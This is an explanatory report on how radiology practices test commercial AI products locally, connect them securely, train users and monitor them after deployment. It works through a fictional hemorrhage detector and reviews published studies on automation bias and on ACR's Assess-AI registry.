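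Breast cancer is confirmed by a biopsy or ruled out by a year or two of follow-up, so readings by even three radiologists are not enough to establish the correct answer. *Performance of a Screening Mammography AI Algorithm Repurposed for Symptomatic Mammography* describes a test of a commercial product at one clinic. The researchers had to exclude many women who lacked a tissue result or follow-up, which left 78 women, 14 of whom had cancer. They acknowledged that the exclusions could bias the sample toward patients with more complete records. With only 14 cancers, a product that found 13 would have a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of about 69% to 99%. The mammograms were also from 2013, so the results may not apply to current equipment.

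### Running the product and examining its errors

The hospital should test the version and settings it intends to use, and run every selected scan through the software. Some scans will fail, perhaps because the patient moved or the software does not recognize the file. Leaving these out makes the product look more reliable than it is. The group should report the failed scans separately, and also calculate the sensitivity with any failed scan that shows bleeding counted as a miss.

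The individual errors in the test results deserve more attention than the totals. HeadFlag missed seven bleeds and raised 16 false alarms, so a radiologist could review all 23 errors in an afternoon. If four of the misses were thin bleeds along the inside of the skull and most of the false alarms were harmless calcium deposits, the hospital could teach its radiologists to watch for those errors. Under ACR's parameter, the chosen measures should inform this training as well as the decision to deploy.

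Local testing will not explain every error. Mahmood and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Voter and colleagues in which a commercial hemorrhage detector was less accurate on a local test set and some of its errors remained unexplained. Mahmood and colleagues also recommend testing with uncommon cases and with images that contain known artifacts, such as streaks from metal. A hospital can add a few of these, but it should report them separately from the main result because they would make the product look worse than it is on ordinary scans.

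The group should then compare subgroups. Suppose HeadFlag flagged 48 of 50 bleeds on scanner 1 (96%) and 25 of 30 on scanner 2 (83%). There may be a problem with scanner 2, but the difference could also be due to chance, because the confidence intervals are 87% to 99% and 66% to 93%. The hospital could check by testing HeadFlag on another 50 or 100 bleeds from scanner 2 in its archive.

Small subgroups can hide a real weakness, and testing many of them can make a product appear weak where it isn't. If a product is 90% sensitive for everyone and a hospital tests it on ten subgroups with 20 bleeds each, there is about a 36% chance that at least one subgroup will show a sensitivity of 75% or less. A hospital should therefore name a few important subgroups in advance, make sure each has enough positive cases, and collect more cases if any other subgroup gives a surprising result.

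Children are an obvious group to test when the product is meant for them. A test that includes "50 children" could consist almost entirely of teenagers, which is presumably why the parameter asks for the ages or age groups. A hospital would need 200 positive cases to measure sensitivity separately for newborns, infants, older children and adolescents with 50 positives in each group. Few general hospitals have that many for any one condition, and most would probably have to rely on a children's hospital's results.

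### Deciding and recording the decision

HeadFlag met both targets. The group could still limit it to scanner 1, or run it silently on scanner 2 until there was more evidence. In this example the group approves it for both scanners because a radiologist reads every scan anyway, and it asks for a separate count of scanner 2's misses after six months. If the product had flagged only 60 of the 80 bleeds, the group should have rejected it or asked the vendor for an explanation. Lowering the target to 75% after seeing that result would have made the test pointless.

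A useful record of the test includes the question, the product version, how the group chose the cases, who decided the correct answers, the targets, the results with their confidence intervals, the errors and the decision. The targets should be dated before the results. An accreditation reviewer could check this in a minute, and it is probably the best available evidence that nobody adjusted the targets to fit the results. A practice does not have to design its own form, since *Testing process for artificial intelligence applications in radiology practice* presents a template developed from experience with several products.

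The hospital should also keep the test scans and their answers where the vendor cannot see them. It can then run the next version on the same cases and compare the two versions.

### Published acceptance tests

One of the largest published tests covered 13 of Aidoc's triage models and 88,645 exams over about two years. Hall (2026) interviewed David Larson and Jason Poff, who co-wrote the study, in *Pertinent Insights on Evaluating the Value of AI Models in Radiology*. Poff directs clinical AI at the national practice Radiology Partners. Before deployment, four radiologists predicted each model's value from its test results and from how tedious, easily missed and clinically important the task was. They expected five models to have high value, five medium and three low.

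After deployment, radiologists' ratings agreed with these predictions for 10 of 12 tasks. This suggests that a careful test can predict which products radiologists will find useful, but fewer than half of the 125 radiologists answered the survey, and it measured their opinions, not whether patients did better. The models also detected findings missing from radiologists' reports on 0.03% to 2.28% of exams, depending on the model, which is another reason not to treat reports as the truth.

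Few practices could test 88,645 exams. Poff told Hall that his team often got a very good sense of a model from just 10 to 20 real cases, especially those where the AI and the radiologist disagreed. This is good advice for learning what kinds of errors a product makes, but 20 cases are too few to measure how often it makes them, since 18 correct results out of 20 are compatible with a true sensitivity of 70%. A practice also has to run many scans to find 20 disagreements. The 400 scans run through HeadFlag produced 23.

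The team also uses a "gain-to-pain ratio", which weighs the extra findings against the false alarms. According to Health Imaging's *5 steps for evaluating radiology AI applications*, Poff's method includes collecting "wow cases", in which the AI made a striking difference. These cases may help persuade skeptical colleagues, but a committee that sees them before the false alarm rate may find it hard to reject the product.

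*Construction and application of high‐quality development model for public hospitals* describes a hospital program that was more thorough in some ways. Before using its commercial products, the hospital tested them on 10,000 past cases, with two expert radiologists reading each case and a third settling disagreements. The AI and a radiologist then read new exams independently in a three-month pilot, and the hospital fully deployed the products after the two agreed on more than 90% of the exams. The reference standard was strong, but when a condition is rare, software that never flags anything would score well on overall agreement, just as it would on accuracy.

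One clear example of a test that changed a decision comes from outside radiology. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested three products that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, using 500 eyes from 250 people. The reference standard found disease in 133 eyes. One product flagged 446, including at least 313 without confirmed disease, so a clinic using it would have referred almost everyone.

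The researchers chose another of the three, which had a specificity of 96% and a sensitivity of 68% (interval 60% to 76%). It missed about 42 of the 133 affected eyes, which is a lot for a screening program. The true uncertainty may be somewhat greater than this interval shows, because two eyes from the same person are not independent. The project team then asked the company to train the algorithm further and make other changes, which took four months. After changes like these, the original figures no longer describe the product in use, so a hospital in the same position should repeat the test on new cases.

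Published cases in which a radiology department tested a commercial product and rejected it are hard to find. Such rejections probably do happen, but a department has little reason to write a paper about one and may worry about its relationship with the vendor. ACR could make these cases more visible by asking accredited facilities to share their test results, including failures, with vendors named.

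## Connecting a product securely and training its users

A product that did well on past scans still has to receive the right new scans and return its results in time, and radiologists have to know what the results mean.

### From the scanner to the radiologist's screen

Hospital systems exchange images and messages using a few shared standards. DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), which dates from 1985, defines the format of medical images and the details stored with them, such as the patient's name and the type of scanner. HL7 (Health Level Seven) messages carry notices between systems, such as a notice that an exam has finished. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a newer HL7 standard that uses web technology. According to *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*, a 2026 review, FHIR can link an exam to the physician's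 order and deliver the report to the patient's electronic record.

Suppose a patient has a head CT at the hospital that uses HeadFlag, the invented hemorrhage detector. The scanner sends the images to the PACS in DICOM format, and an HL7 message signals that the exam is complete. *Bringing AI to the clinic* describes a setup in which this message prompts the PACS to add the exam to the radiologists' worklist and notifies the AI platform that the images are ready. The message does not include how the technologist acquired the images, so the platform often has to query the PACS to check that the exam suits the product. It then retrieves and prepares the images, runs the analysis and sends back the result.

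Sending the AI's results back is less standardized. *Interactive Multimedia Reporting Technical Considerations*, a 2022 white paper, noted that AI systems produced output in various formats, some proprietary. The AI Results profile, from the initiative Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise, is meant to give this output a common format. Connections still vary between institutions, according to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, partly because hospitals' archives and record systems predate this kind of AI.

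ACR's practice parameter advises against permanently storing or communicating AI output that a qualified end-user has not incorporated into the usual report. If patients can see AI results in an online portal, a false alarm could frighten them before any physician has looked at the scan.

### Misrouted, rejected and late exams

Routing rules usually depend on exam labels. If HeadFlag's platform looks for exams called "CT head without contrast" and a manager renames them "CT brain", the software stops receiving scans, though the radiologists see no change. A rule can also be too loose and send a child's scan to a product for adults. An unconscious patient may arrive under a temporary name, and if staff correct the record during the analysis, the result may come back under the temporary name, which no longer matches the record.

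The software may reject an exam because the patient moved or images are missing. ACR encourages manufacturers to show whether each exam is processing, finished or rejected. Technologists can prevent some rejections, and the parameter recommends that those who work with an AI product learn what images it needs and how to fix poor ones.

Results can also arrive too late, because the same message starts the analysis and adds the exam to the radiologists' queue. Suppose each scan takes one minute to reach HeadFlag's server and two minutes to analyze. A result after three minutes is useful if the scan would otherwise wait 20 minutes to be read. But if five patients arrive at once after a road accident and the server handles one scan at a time, the last result takes 11 minutes, and only the first two meet the hospital's five-minute target. A hospital should therefore test the software with several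 scans at once, since it is slowest when the order of the queue matters most.

### Security and privacy

An earlier draft of the parameter told practices to follow their organization's security rules and decide how to store AI results, but gave few details. The version that went to the Council is much more specific. Most of its points relate to HIPAA, the US law that protects patients' health information.

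ACR recommends that practices de-identify data to HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard whenever feasible before using it to locally test, retrain or adjust a model. This means removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers and most dates. Deleting the name from a DICOM file's header is not enough, because the name may also appear as text in the image, and someone could reconstruct a face from a detailed head CT.

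Full de-identification is harder in live use because the result has to return to the right patient. If a manufacturer will handle identifiable data, ACR recommends that the practice verify the company's security and, before deployment, sign a business associate agreement, in which the company accepts legal duties to protect the data. The agreement should cover the particular use, because permission to analyze a scan is different from permission to keep it and train the product's next version on it. The practice should also check that its privacy notice to patients covers the new use. ACR encourages openness with patients even where the law does not require it.

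Practices should encrypt data in storage and in transit, and limit access to approved devices, networks and users. Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk but does little against someone who logs in with a stolen password, so ACR also recommends multifactor authentication where feasible.

The practice should keep an auditable log of the data the AI accesses. HeadFlag normally opens about 20 head CTs a day, so if its account opens 4,000 mammograms overnight, someone should find out why. The log can reveal this only if a person or an automatic alarm checks it. Staff should report any unauthorized access or disclosure to the practice's legal, compliance or privacy lead. The practice must also notify the Department of Health and Human Services where the law requires it.

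Assessors will probably find these controls easier to check than a product's accuracy. They can see whether a contract is signed or whether a login needs a second factor. A small practice may not be able to test a vendor's encryption itself, so it would have to rely on the contract and on outside security audits.

### When the AI is down

ACR recommends that qualified end-users help design a way of working without the AI, or be trained in one. The practice should also have a plan for telling people how long an outage will last and what to do in the meantime.

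The first difficulty is noticing the outage. In August, HeadFlag raised 56 alerts, or fewer than two a day. If they came at random times, more than half of all eight-hour shifts would pass without an alert even when the software was working. A night without alerts is therefore weak evidence of an outage, so the hospital needs an automatic warning when eligible scans arrive but the software does not analyze them.

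For HeadFlag, the plan could be to put a notice on the worklist and have the emergency department phone the radiologist about urgent head CTs. Someone should also decide whether to run the missed scans through the software later. ACR suggests scheduling updates when they will have little impact. For triage software, the middle of the night may not be such a time, because fewer radiologists are working and a queue can build up.

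### What users need to know

Under the parameter, training should match the complexity of the task and state which patients the product is for, including their ages. Users should also have access to the manufacturer's instructions, understand the product's known limitations, and know how scanners, patients and prevalence affect its performance. HeadFlag's radiologists would need to know that about half of its alerts are false and that it tends to miss thin bleeds along the inside of the skull.

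They also need to know what it means when there is no alert.

| Why there is no alert | What the radiologist can conclude |
|---|---|
| HeadFlag analyzed the scan and did not flag it | Bleeding is unlikely, but about 1 in 200 of these scans shows it |
| The routing rules excluded the scan | Nothing |
| HeadFlag rejected the scan | Nothing about bleeding, though the images may be poor |
| The analysis is still running | Nothing yet |
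| The system is down | Nothing |

The 1 in 200 chance of bleeding in a scan that HeadFlag analyzed but did not flag follows from its local test results and a prevalence of 5%. For a typical head CT that the software never analyzed, the chance is 1 in 20. If both scans look the same on the worklist, radiologists cannot tell which one has ten times the risk. After its earlier draft, ACR added a recommendation that end-users should know when a product has run and produced a result, if it runs while they are working.

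ACR also strengthened its advice on later training. The draft encouraged extra training once a product had been in use for some time, while the Council's text calls for it after every new product version or change in intended use. This change is sensible because radiologists adapt to a product's mistakes, and an update can make what they learned out of date. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 interview study about chest X-ray software, radiologists described learning where the AI tends to go wrong and rechecking those areas. If HeadFlag's next version finds thin bleeds but misses more bleeds at the back of the brain, a radiologist who learned the old weaknesses will keep rechecking for thin bleeds when the back of the brain needs more attention.

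General courses cannot teach users how one version of a product behaves on a particular hospital's scanners. The Radiological Society of North America's AI certificate, which has six modules according to Imaging Technology News, may well help radiologists ask better questions, but it will not teach them this. Training inside a hospital can be too narrow. A radiologist in *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice* described sessions that would show how the applications look and "what buttons to press". Users need such sessions, but also need training that prepares them for wrong answers from the product.

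### Triage software used for diagnosis

In April 2022, the FDA warned health care providers about software that looks for large vessel occlusion, a blockage in a large brain artery and a common cause of stroke. The FDA had cleared this software to move urgent scans up the queue. FDA's *Product Classification* says such software provides no information from its analysis beyond triage and notification. However, FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) said that information from real-world use suggested providers might not know this. The agency warned that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death, but did not say whether it had harmed anyone.

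A neurologist could misuse the product when a patient arrives at night with signs of a stroke. Seeing no alert on their phone, the neurologist might assume that the large arteries are open and look for another cause. But the blockage could be in an artery at the back of the brain, which the product was not designed to evaluate. A radiologist will still read the scan, but the patient may lose time in which doctors could have removed the clot. The FDA advised providers to check which arteries a product covers and to remember that a scan without an alert may still show a blockage.

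Vivek Bansal, a physician interviewed in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, thought any overreliance might come from teams trying to do the right thing for the patient with little time. If so, training only the radiologists would miss many of the people at risk of it. The parameter's training advice is mainly for qualified end-users and technologists, but emergency physicians and neurologists may also receive the alerts.

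Using triage software for diagnosis is not necessarily forbidden, because clinicians may use medical products outside their labeled purpose, as BioWorld noted in its coverage of the warning. Under ACR's parameter, a practice should do this only after making an informed decision, which would require a different local test with stricter targets. HeadFlag missed about 9% of bleeds in its test. When it is used for triage, those patients stay in the ordinary queue, but if physicians used it to decide who could go home, they could send about 9 of every 100 patients with bleeding home untreated. The more common problem is probably that staff gradually begin to treat the lack of an alert as a normal result, without anyone having decided to use the software for diagnosis.

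### Automation bias

Even people who know what a product is for may accept its mistakes. Automation bias can lead a radiologist to believe a false alarm or overlook something the software did not mark. Nina Kottler, a radiologist who helped write the parameter, told Knowable Magazine that in both cases the AI changes radiologists' level of suspicion without their realizing it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes the best-known early experiment, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced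 radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps probably overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they also include any help the correct ones gave. The AI was also simulated, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often.

A newer experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used a real product, software from the company Lunit. Ten readers from the British breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and then again with the software six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed. On those, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on the images slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47.

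False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 mammograms without cancer that the software had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. This may be because the software scores each mark, and a low score is reassuring. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the marks scored 35%, 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who wrongly wanted to recall the woman fell from six to two. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had only 14 mammograms and the AI reading always came second.

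False alarms did mislead some readers in another experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 MRI exams with and without a commercial AI product. The product made at least one false mark on half of the exams. The three least experienced readers were certain that the falsely marked spot had no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it. They also recommended follow-up MRI 21 times with AI, compared with nine times without it. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

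AI can still do more good than harm. Sensitivity across the nine readers in Kim and colleagues' study rose from 88% to 97% with the software, and they read faster. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a mammography product misses 10 of every 100 cancers. If the rates from Taib and colleagues applied, readers would find about seven of those 10 on their own but only four with the AI. The product would still be worthwhile if it helped them find more than three extra cancers among the other 90.

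In a trial of an accurate AI model for lung pathology, the model helped pathologists far more often than it misled them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that eight pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the model's help. They corrected 477 of their unaided errors and switched from a correct diagnosis to the model's wrong one only 12 times. However, the model was wrong in just 120 cases, and in at least 81 of those the pathologists' unaided diagnosis was also wrong. That leaves at most 39 cases in which the model contradicted a correct diagnosis, and the pathologists gave up their diagnosis in at least 31% of them. The harm was rare mainly because the model was rarely wrong, and the pathologists do not seem to have been especially good at resisting its errors.

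### Whether display design or training helps

Some of the most promising evidence concerns heatmaps, which color the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. In a 2026 study led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms first without AI, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one BI-RADS category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when the AI's advice came first, the radiologists followed wrong recommendations 36.1% of the time without heatmaps and 17.8% with them.

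This is a large reduction, but heatmaps may not work as well in practice, for two reasons. Readers always saw the heatmaps last and may have become more skeptical by then. The heatmaps also came from the AI model, while the researchers had altered the recommendations, so a heatmap might have conflicted with a false recommendation and helped readers spot the error. When an AI makes its own mistake, the heatmap may well support it. Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

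*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 82.6% of questions correctly with a language model's help, compared with 70.8% without it. When the model's advice included a supporting citation, the physicians were more likely to accept correct advice, but their resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%. A radiology department that uses AI to draft reports should not assume that adding references makes the drafts safer.

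Pesapane also advises radiologists to form their own opinion before opening the AI result. This is sensible and easy to do, but it may not be enough. In his study, radiologists who saw the AI's wrong recommendation only after reading the mammogram still moved toward it 33.9% of the time, almost as often as those who saw it first. Writing down their first impression might make them less willing to change it, though the study does not appear to have tested this separately.

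The benefit of training is less clear. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, a 2026 article on three experiments, supports warning people that an AI can be wrong, but its participants were classifying invented tissue samples. By contrast, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

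*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Those who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it could not show whether the training reduced the effect of the errors, but the training did not eliminate it.

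All 44 physicians would have had a perfect training log. If ACR's assessors check only logs, they will learn who attended and perhaps which version the session covered, but not whether anyone can recognize the product's mistakes. They could learn more on a site visit by asking a radiologist what a missing HeadFlag alert means, or by asking an emergency physician whether the software can rule out a bleed.

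A facility could also measure automation bias directly. HeadFlag missed seven bleeds in its local test, and the hospital has 12 radiologists. The hospital could mix those seven scans with ordinary ones, show HeadFlag's output to only six of the radiologists, and compare how many bleeds each group finds. Each group would produce 42 readings of those seven scans. If the radiologists found the bleed in 34 readings without the software but only 25 with it, the hospital would have good reason to change its training or the way it displays results. The comparison would be rough because seven scans are very few and people may read more carefully in a test, so finding no difference would not prove that the radiologists were safe from the bias.

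## Monitoring performance and deciding when to stop

ACR recommends that practices continuously monitor an AI product once it is in use. Periodic reports should cover accuracy, calibration, drift, performance in patient subgroups, and whether exams follow the routing rules. The practice should also log when radiologists accept or override the AI's output, and review any harm the AI may have contributed to. According to *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, no rule requires American radiology practices to monitor AI continuously, and the FDA's oversight after deployment is limited to measures such as adverse event reports and required studies.

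Measuring accuracy requires confirmed diagnoses, which hospitals do not have for most routine scans. Two radiologists can re-read 400 scans for a local test, but few hospitals could have 610 head CTs re-read every month. Practices therefore have to rely mostly on measures that do not require a confirmed diagnosis, and on radiologists' reports as a substitute for one.

### Measures that do not need the diagnosis

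Routing is the easiest to monitor. The hospital compares the number of scans that should have reached the software with the number it analyzed. For HeadFlag, the fictional hemorrhage detector, the August figures were 610 and 604. A computer can make this comparison every day, and a daily check would have exposed the routing fault in Dublin.

Alerts are also easy to count. HeadFlag raised 56 in August. If nothing changes, the monthly number should vary by chance between about 35 and 77, so 100 alerts after a scanner upgrade would be a clear reason to investigate. A steady number is less informative, because HeadFlag would still raise 56 alerts if it missed ten more bleeds a month and raised ten more false alarms.

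*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system built around measures like these. The system tracks whether the product's inputs and outputs stay stable, and how far the outputs have moved from those recorded when the product went live. The product's own uncertainty helps staff choose which cases to review first. Tracking inputs matters because radiologists may not notice when they change. Dana Smetherman, ACR's chief executive, gave Radiology Business the example of a change in CT slice thickness.

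*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a trial of this approach at two trusts in Britain's National Health Service. The researchers ran two AI products on past adult chest X-rays. The system marked a small proportion of images as unusual, mostly because of quality problems that staff could correct. Both products' outputs were stable for most findings, which is reassuring but does not prove that the products were accurate.

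### Measures that do

The UK's Royal College of Radiologists, in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), advises departments to audit AI output against a reference standard where possible. Ideally the standard is a pathology result or the patient's final outcome, though outcomes can take months or longer to arrive. Departments may instead use the radiologist's report or a later scan.

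Calibration is how closely a product's probabilities match actual outcomes. If software gives 200 lung nodules a 10% chance of being malignant, about 20 should be malignant. If 40 are, the software understates the risk, even if it ranks the nodules in the right order. A hospital can check calibration only for products that report a probability, and only after it knows the diagnoses.

Bleeds that both the software and the radiologist missed are the hardest errors to find. If one in 200 of the scans that both called clear shows a bleed, a hospital that re-read 100 of those scans at random would have about a 60% chance of finding no missed bleeds. It could learn more by re-reading the first scans of patients who came back within a few weeks and had a bleed on the second. This search would miss patients who went to another hospital, but it would concentrate on those whose condition was serious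 enough to bring them back.

### Override logs

ACR recommends a standard form for recording when users accept, reject or override AI output, and wants practices to use the records for peer learning and quality improvement. The Mayo Clinic has a well-developed version of this for some of the software it built. *State of the AI* (Cole Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a viewer in which radiologists review the output of four algorithms and press a button to accept it, reject it or send it to a specialist for correction. The log of these choices can undercount use because radiologists can look at a result without pressing a button.

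The override rate is hard to interpret without knowing what is normal for the product. In August, radiologists marked "disagree" on 29 of HeadFlag's 56 alerts (52%), which was close to expected because the local test had predicted that about half would be false. A rise to 75% would suggest a problem with the product or a fall in prevalence. A drop to 10% might mean that HeadFlag had improved, or that radiologists were clicking "agree" without looking. A short list of reasons for disagreeing, such as "calcium" or "streaks from metal", would make the log more useful, because a new pattern of errors could show up before the overall rate changed much.

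HeadFlag's log covers only its alerts. If HeadFlag misses a bleed, the radiologist has no alert to override, so a product could lose much of its sensitivity without any change in the log. To measure the misses, the hospital has to check scans that had no alert against their radiology reports.

### How Assess-AI works

ACR's Assess-AI registry automates this comparison. ACR introduced the registry at the 2024 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, as Radiology Business reported, and described its technical design in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* in 2026.

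ACR Connect, a program that runs on the facility's own server or private cloud, gathers the AI result, exam details such as the scanner and protocol, the patient's demographics, and the text of the radiologist's report. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the exam date is the only protected health information that a facility has to send. ACR supplies tools to remove the rest, but the facility is responsible for checking that they worked and can preview the data before sending it. The facility keeps its own key for linking each record to the patient.

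The registry converts different vendors' outputs into a common format, and a commercial large language model extracts the finding from the radiologist's report. In ACR's sample prompt, the model must answer "positive" or "negative" to whether the radiologist reports intracranial hemorrhage. ACR calls the answer a "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it. The exam is concordant if the answer matches the imaging AI's result and discordant if it doesn't, such as when HeadFlag flags a scan but the report describes only harmless calcium.

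The facility can see its concordance rate for each product on a dashboard that ACR updates monthly. It can compare this rate with the national rate or the rate for facilities of a similar type, region and trauma level, but it cannot see another organization's results. It can also break the results down by age, sex or scanner manufacturer, as Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026) explain in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*. They give the example of a scanner software upgrade that lowers concordance for one AI model. The facility could find the connection by filtering by scanner and software version, then raise it with the vendor.

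To investigate a discordant exam, a reviewer at the facility uses the local key to find the patient and opens the scan, the report and the AI output together in ACR's Forensics App. The reviewer decides why the report and the AI output disagree and can send feedback to the registry. Patients' identities stay inside the facility.

ACR's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) describes another report, which shows whether the exam details, AI result and radiology report have all arrived for each exam. ACR intends it as a check on the data feed, but it could also reveal scans the software never analyzed, provided the facility sends the details of every eligible exam.

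ACR lists 12 uses that the registry supports:

- In the head and neck: intracranial hemorrhage, large vessel occlusion, brain mass effect (swelling or a mass pushing on the brain), obstructive hydrocephalus (blocked fluid in the brain) and cervical spine fracture.
- In the chest and abdomen: pulmonary embolism, pneumothorax (collapsed lung), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), pneumoperitoneum (free air in the abdomen) and misplaced tubes.
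- Measurements: bone age and breast density.

Most of these are yes-or-no findings, which suit the method. For bone age, someone has to decide how many months' difference still counts as agreement. In July 2026 ACR said it was working to add models that draft whole reports.

Fees range from $1,500 for the smallest practices to $12,500 for the largest, plus $500 for those new to ACR's registries. A large organization can also build its own monitoring system. Radiology Partners, a national practice, uses language models to compare reports with AI output before and after deployment, according to Radiology Business' *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment*.

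### How accurate the labels are

ACR acknowledges that language models can hallucinate and be overconfident, and says it tests its prompts and monitors the models' performance. Its FAQs and its summary of the journal article do not give an error rate.

Evidence from a similar task is fairly encouraging. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi (2026) had GPT-5.4 label 24,434 chest CT reports for 18 kinds of abnormality. Its labels agreed with the dataset's existing ones 96.4% of the time, but the existing labels contained errors, so this figure is not the model's accuracy. On 100 reports that radiologists had labeled by hand, a majority vote of several language models did best overall, which suggests a registry should not depend on one model. The cloud service's safety filter also blocked 12 reports, so a registry would need a way to handle such gaps.

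Even a small rate of labeling errors can distort measured sensitivity when a condition is rare. Suppose radiologists report bleeding on 50 of 1,000 scans, and the language model labels all 50 correctly but also labels 10 of the other 950 as positive. The labels are 99% accurate. If the AI product flags 45 of the real 50 and none of the 10 mislabeled scans, its measured sensitivity is 45 out of 60, or 75%, instead of the correct 90%. A hospital that sees such a drop should check a sample of the labels before concluding that the product has gotten worse.

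Some reports do not fit a yes-or-no answer. A radiologist may write that a faint bright spot is "probably calcium, but repeat the scan in six hours", or that an old bleed has not changed. A language model has to label each of these yes or no, and a new version of the model could label them differently, which would look like drift in the product being monitored.

### What overall concordance hides

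Suppose radiologists report bleeding on 50 of 1,000 head CTs. An AI product flags 30 of those and raises 30 false alarms.

| | Bleeding reported | No bleeding reported |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the scan | 30 | 30 |
| AI did not flag the scan | 20 | 920 |

The AI and the reports agree on 950 of the 1,000 scans, so concordance is 95%. Yet the AI misses 40% of the reported bleeds, and half of its alerts are false. Concordance is high because most scans show no bleeding, and the AI and the reports agree on nearly all of those.

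Concordance also depends on prevalence. With the same sensitivity and specificity, this product would agree with the reports on about 96% of scans at a facility where 1% show bleeding, but on 91% where 15% do. A trauma center could therefore look worse than an outpatient center with the same software, which is a good reason for ACR to offer comparisons with similar facilities.

A practice can avoid most of this problem by giving two other figures, the share of reported bleeds that the AI flagged (60% here) and the share of alerts that the report confirmed (50%). ACR lets facilities download their case data as a spreadsheet, so they should be able to calculate both. An accreditation reviewer who sees only an overall concordance rate could reasonably ask for these two figures.

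The national benchmark can also mislead. ACR's dashboard shows the national rate with its 95% confidence interval and marks the facility's own rate beside it. If the national data included 100,000 exams with 95% concordance, the interval would run from about 94.9% to 95.1%. A hospital with 600 exams a month could be almost two points above or below 95% by chance, so a mark outside the interval is not evidence of a problem. When few facilities take part, the benchmark may mostly reflect one or two large systems. Only four health systems were fully live in the registry at the last published count.

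As in a local test scored against reports, when the AI and the radiologist make the same error, it counts as agreement, so no reviewer will open the exam. Shared errors may become more common as radiologists get used to a product. If they see the AI result before writing the report and tend to follow it, concordance will rise whether or not the AI is right. In the FAMOS trial, agreement between radiologists and AI stayed stable at one trust but increased over three months at the other, which the researchers saw as a possible sign of growing automation bias. The AI may also have worked better on the later patients. A practice should not assume that rising concordance is good news, so it could have a radiologist who has not seen the AI output re-read a few of the concordant positive scans each month.

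### How long it takes to detect drift

A practice needs to know how far a monthly figure can fall before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Suppose a detector at a large hospital normally flags 90% of reported bleeds, and radiologists report 50 bleeds a month. The standard error measures how much the monthly figure typically varies by chance:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 50) ≈ 4.2 percentage points

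Here p is the normal sensitivity and n is the number of bleeds. Control charts commonly raise an alarm when a result is more than three standard errors from normal. The lower limit is then about 77%, so a month at 80% raises no alarm, even though the detector missed twice as many bleeds as usual.

Over three months there are 150 bleeds, the standard error falls to 2.4 points, and the limit rises to about 83%, so a result of 80% now triggers the alarm. By then the detector has missed about 30 bleeds instead of 15.

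Chance can still delay the alarm. If the true sensitivity has fallen to 80%, the three-month figure will be below the limit only about three times in four. The 90% baseline is also uncertain because it usually comes from a modest-sized local test. If the true sensitivity had been 85% all along, the three-month alarm would go off almost one time in five even without any drift.

Smaller hospitals have to wait longer. HeadFlag's hospital has about 30 bleeds a month, so it would need five months to collect 150. For a subgroup with five positive cases a month, collecting 150 would take two and a half years.

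| | Bleeds | Lower limit | Does a result of 80% trigger the alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hospital, one month | 50 | 77% | No |
| Large hospital, three months | 150 | 83% | Yes |
| HeadFlag's hospital, one month | 30 | 74% | No |
| HeadFlag's hospital, five months | 150 | 83% | Yes |

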